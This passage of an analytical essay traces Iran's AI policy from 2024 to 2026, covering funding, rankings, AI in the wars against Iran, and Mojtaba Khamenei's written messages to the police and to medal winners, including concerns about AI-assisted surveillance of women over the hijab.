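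Khamenei also did not consider that an agency might protect a country like Iran. The Commerce Department can now refuse a chip licence without giving Iran a hearing, and Iran has no vote on the rules. In an international body, Iran would at least have a seat, perhaps allies, and a treaty to cite, as it cites Article IV today. Weaker states could ask for access to computing power in exchange for inspections. Bargaining over such a treaty would fit the anti-monopoly principle of the National AI Document.

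Iran's experience gives it grounds to doubt such a bargain. Neither its treaty right nor the 2015 agreement stopped the United States from re-imposing sanctions in 2018. But the United States acted on its own, while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits.

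## Policy, war and a new Supreme Leader, September 2024 to December 2026

Khamenei wanted President Pezeshkian's government to continue with the National AI Organization and put it directly under the president. The government preferred a looser arrangement. First Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref, an electrical engineer with a doctorate from Stanford, led a council on AI with a three-year programme. The vice presidency for science also kept a central role, and in April Recorded Future (2025) still described it as the office overseeing the strategy. Parliament took up its own national AI bill that year, so Iran again had several bodies working on the same subject, a problem Hasani Ahangar had complained about in 2024.

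Bokaei, who had warned that a single powerful organisation would attract sanctions, might have seen some merit in this. But someone still had to allocate Iran's few chips, and a council of officials with other jobs might struggle to do that quickly.

In early 2025 the government announced roughly $115 million for AI. This was slightly above the highest estimate of Iran's AI funding in 2024, but only about 1.4 per cent of the $8 billion in investment that the roadmap called for. At the A100 chip's original price of around $10,000, the whole sum would have bought about 11,500 chips, less than half the number Bokaei thought were used for GPT-4. That would have left nothing for buildings, electricity or engineers, and Iranian buyers pay more for chips because sanctions force them to go through middlemen.

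Iranian developers have mostly worked around the shortage by adapting foreign models. In 2024 the Tehran company Part released Dorna, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with further training in Persian. University of Tehran researchers built PersianMind on the older Llama 2. Adapting these models takes skill and the results are useful, but Meta did the expensive part of the training, which places the Iranian developers somewhere between what Khamenei called end-users and masters of the deep layers.

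In March 2025 Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science, presented a prototype of a national AI platform meant to keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. Foreign sanctions are one reason to want this. Another is that the Iranian state has itself repeatedly cut the connection during unrest, which cuts Iranian companies off from foreign AI services.

### How close Iran came to the top ten

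Officials kept repeating Khamenei's themes while the institutions changed. In January 2025 the head of the Revolutionary Guards' Imam Hussein University spoke of "smart governance", which recalls Khamenei's 2021 remark that AI would play a part in how people run the world. Aref repeated the top-ten goal in October 2025.

In June 2026 Afshin said Iran ranked between 12th and 14th in the world in creating AI knowledge. He was presumably referring to research papers, the measure on which Iran has usually done best, but even this rank fell short of Khamenei's minimum. Iran may also have slipped in the ranking, since Farhikhtegan had reported ninth place in 2020, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

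The Oxford Insights index gives Iran a much worse result because it measures different things. It scores governments on about forty indicators, including whether they have an AI strategy, the strength of the country's technology companies, and the quality of its data and networks. Iran rose three places to 91st in 2024, the year it issued the National AI Document. Publishing a strategy can earn points, so the rise does not show that Iranians were making or using more AI.

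Neither measure shows whether Iran could do without other countries' technology, so neither fits Khamenei's purpose very well. A researcher can write a good paper about a small model on a few chips, but the government would still depend on foreign suppliers for a large one.

### AI as a weapon used against Iran

After his August 2024 warning about AI, Khamenei seems to have said little else on the subject that drew as much attention. Coverage of his meeting with sports champions and science medallists on 20 October 2025 was mostly about his reply to President Trump. Trump had said that American bombs destroyed Iran's nuclear industry, and Khamenei told him to keep dreaming.

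By then Iran had been through the first of two wars. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025 and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. The Associated Press reported that month that Israeli intelligence had used AI to sift through data while preparing the attack. The second war began on 28 February 2026 with the strikes that killed Khamenei. The United States has used AI in its attacks since then, according to a photo caption in The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026).

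Iranian officials increasingly spoke of AI as something their enemies were using against them, including Pezeshkian in August 2026 and Iran's UN envoy Gholamhossein Darzi in November. In between, the science minister warned that AI could bring about an "invisible dictatorship". Press TV combined this warning with concern about AI in warfare in *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of ‘invisible dictatorship’* (2026), which it tagged with the war in Gaza and the attacks on Iran.

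In 2024 Khamenei feared that other countries would stop Iran from using AI, whereas these officials objected to what other countries did with it. The two concerns can lead to opposite policies. A government that expects others to deny it a technology has reason to distrust an international agency, but a government under attack from AI-assisted weapons might want international limits on them, and someone would have to check that states complied.

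The idea of an invisible dictatorship partly predated the wars. The National AI Document of July 2024 already aimed to prevent the misuse of AI for domination. The wars gave officials a concrete example, which let them present domination by AI as something foreigners were doing to Iran.

Iran was a target, but it also used AI itself. Khamenei had told the cabinet in 2024 that the armed forces already did so. Recorded Future (2026) concluded that from January to June 2026 AI "almost certainly" increased the speed, scale and effectiveness of Iranian operations, which included cyberattacks and propaganda. It also expected Iran to benefit from Russia's progress with AI-enabled drones. These are an American security company's judgements about a hostile state, and the size of the effect is hard to establish from outside, but they are consistent with Khamenei's own statement.

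### A Leader known only from texts

Mojtaba Khamenei took office without appearing in public. In an early message after the killing of the intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, he told the ministry's remaining staff to fill the gap and let no enemy "at home and abroad" feel safe, according to a German Press Agency report carried by the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg.

He also stayed away from his father's funeral in July. Officials cited security, but The Week's *Security threats or severe injuries?* (2026) describes foreign reports that the strike had left him with severe burns and leg wounds. Iranian authorities called his injuries superficial. Axios' *Iran's supreme leader pledges revenge for his father's assassination* (2026) reported that he published a statement after the burial saying revenge "will most certainly be carried out". He was still communicating only in writing in late August,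 according to Ajel News' *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei urges unity, warns against exposing weaknesses* (2026), and his two October messages that mention AI were also written.

There is video of Ali Khamenei giving his warning about an AI agency, but only official text of his son's remarks on AI. Leaders everywhere have help with their messages, so this doesn't mean that someone else is deciding what the son thinks. But a passing mention of AI could easily be a drafter's wording, so it is weak evidence of his AI policy.

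### The message to the police

On 8 October 2026 Mojtaba Khamenei wrote to Iran's national police force, FARAJA, for its annual Police Week. Al-Alam (2026), Iran's Arabic-language state channel, paraphrases the passage on AI. He called for more support for the force in personnel, equipment and software, and especially in technology, "including the purposeful use of artificial intelligence in data analysis", so that the police could do their work better and more easily. He did not specify the data or explain what "purposeful" meant.

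Most of the message is about courage and loss. Press TV's *Leader hails Iran’s police for standing firm against enemy’s malicious blows* (2026) translates him as saying that the enemy struck the force "from the highest levels to its fingertips" during the "second and third imposed wars", the official names for the wars of 2025 and 2026. (The first was Iraq's invasion in 1980.) He said officers kept working in streets and vehicles as they had in their bases. He called security a divine blessing and police work a form of jihad, and said officers could increase public trust through their conduct.

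The message was about the police, and Al-Alam and Press TV both put the force's resilience in their headlines. The National based its headline on the AI clause, reporting a call for "greater use of AI to strengthen security", with a line below it about AI in defence systems. The headline is defensible, because a leader who asks for better technology and names AI presumably wants more of it, but it makes AI the main subject. The line about defence also shifts the topic from police data to weapons.

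The request has a practical justification. A police force that has lost commanders and buildings has to coordinate people scattered across a city, and software that sorts reports or finds patterns in them could help. Police in many countries use such tools to investigate ordinary crime.

In Iran, though, the same force enforces the compulsory hijab and suppresses protests. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster in London that opposes the government, described in 2025 how the authorities in Isfahan reportedly used surveillance cameras and contactless payment readers to identify women who went without the hijab. The women and their families then received threatening messages. The authorities also deactivated the SIM cards of journalists and activists.

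Iran International also reported two plans that show where police could use data analysis. In October 2024 FARAJA began to equip 50,000 officers with body cameras that send live video to command centres. In May 2025 the traffic police, who had previously used cameras to read number plates, announced that they would use facial recognition on pedestrians who break the rules. People can't watch live video from 50,000 cameras, but software can search it for a face, match the face to an identity record and do the same the next day. A single clause about data analysis could therefore greatly change how the cameras are used.

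The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, whose findings do not depend on an opposition broadcaster, raised similar concerns in March 2025. It reported that the authorities had installed facial recognition at the entrance of a Tehran university and used drones to watch for women without the hijab. They also had a mobile app, Nazer, through which police and approved members of the public could report women in vehicles.

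Al-Alam's account of Mojtaba Khamenei's message mentions no legal limit on what the police may analyse, and no court or other body to check them. His appeal for trust-building behaviour leaves restraint to the officers. The message does not mention the hijab in connection with AI, and he may have had burglary or espionage in mind. But the science minister had warned of an invisible dictatorship three weeks earlier, and that phrase could fairly describe a system that identifies a woman from a camera and threatens her family by text message.

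### The message to the medallists

Mojtaba Khamenei's message of 26 October to winners of scientific and sporting medals was closer to his father's speeches on science. In the opening, which Al-Alam (2026) printed in Arabic, he congratulated them on their success in olympiads in subjects including astronomy, mathematics, biology, "computing and artificial intelligence", and the humanities. Phoenix TV (2026), a Hong Kong broadcaster, reported that he also praised the winners' practical achievements in AI, aerospace and medicine.

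He argued that science makes a country strong. According to Al-Alam's introduction, he based this on "knowledge is power", a saying from the Islamic tradition that his father often quoted. He wanted a deeper and faster scientific revival than before, and the channel's headline gives the experience of the two wars as the reason. His father had asked for much the same in June 2024. According to Leader.ir (2024), he told olympiad medallists that the country needed a "scientific surge" and that they were worth more than their medals.

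Other parts of the message closely follow the November 2021 speech in which Ali Khamenei set the top-ten goal. His son also blamed colonialism and, according to Phoenix TV's summary, accused the West of using "neo-colonialism" to stop Iran's development. Both men wanted universities to work more closely with industry, and researchers to solve the country's practical problems. The son hoped Persian would become one of the world's main scientific languages, a slightly more modest goal than his father's.

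HispanTV's *Líder traza una hoja de ruta* (2026), from Iran's Spanish-language state channel, says he called on the scientific elite to break through the barriers of science and move the world's centre of knowledge to Iran. This goal is much more ambitious than tenth place in AI. It is also much harder to check, because nobody has agreed what the world's centre of knowledge is or how to tell when it has moved.

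Mojtaba Khamenei defined "elite" more broadly than his father's meetings with scientists would suggest. He included people who sacrifice themselves for others, naming Rizali Khajavi, a farmer who stopped a train before it could hit a rockfall, and Ali Landi, a teenager who died after rescuing two women from a fire. He also praised soldiers and the war dead. According to Al-Manar (2026), the Lebanese channel run by Hezbollah, he described the hijab of Iran's women athletes as a mark of honour. This gives the police little reason to think he wants the dress rules relaxed, though it doesn't address how they should use their cameras.

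The wars have made Mojtaba Khamenei's language about science more military. In September he told students that knowledge and morality would form an "iron shield" and "cut off" the hands of aggressors, in the words of Press TV's *‘Iron shield’* (2026). His father had described universities as a defence in 2022, but was talking mainly about domination and dependence. By 2026 Israel had killed Iranian scientists in their homes, and Mojtaba Khamenei said each death would only make Iran more determined, according to Phoenix TV.

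AI is less prominent in his messages than in his father's two best-known remarks. Phoenix TV's short summary of the October message mentions neither the top-ten goal nor an international agency, though it may have left them out. Press TV's *Leader outlines roadmap for an ‘ever-stronger Iran’* (2026) presented the message as being about "scientific authority" in general. He may regard his father's goal as settled policy, or he may not have given AI much separate thought while managing a war.
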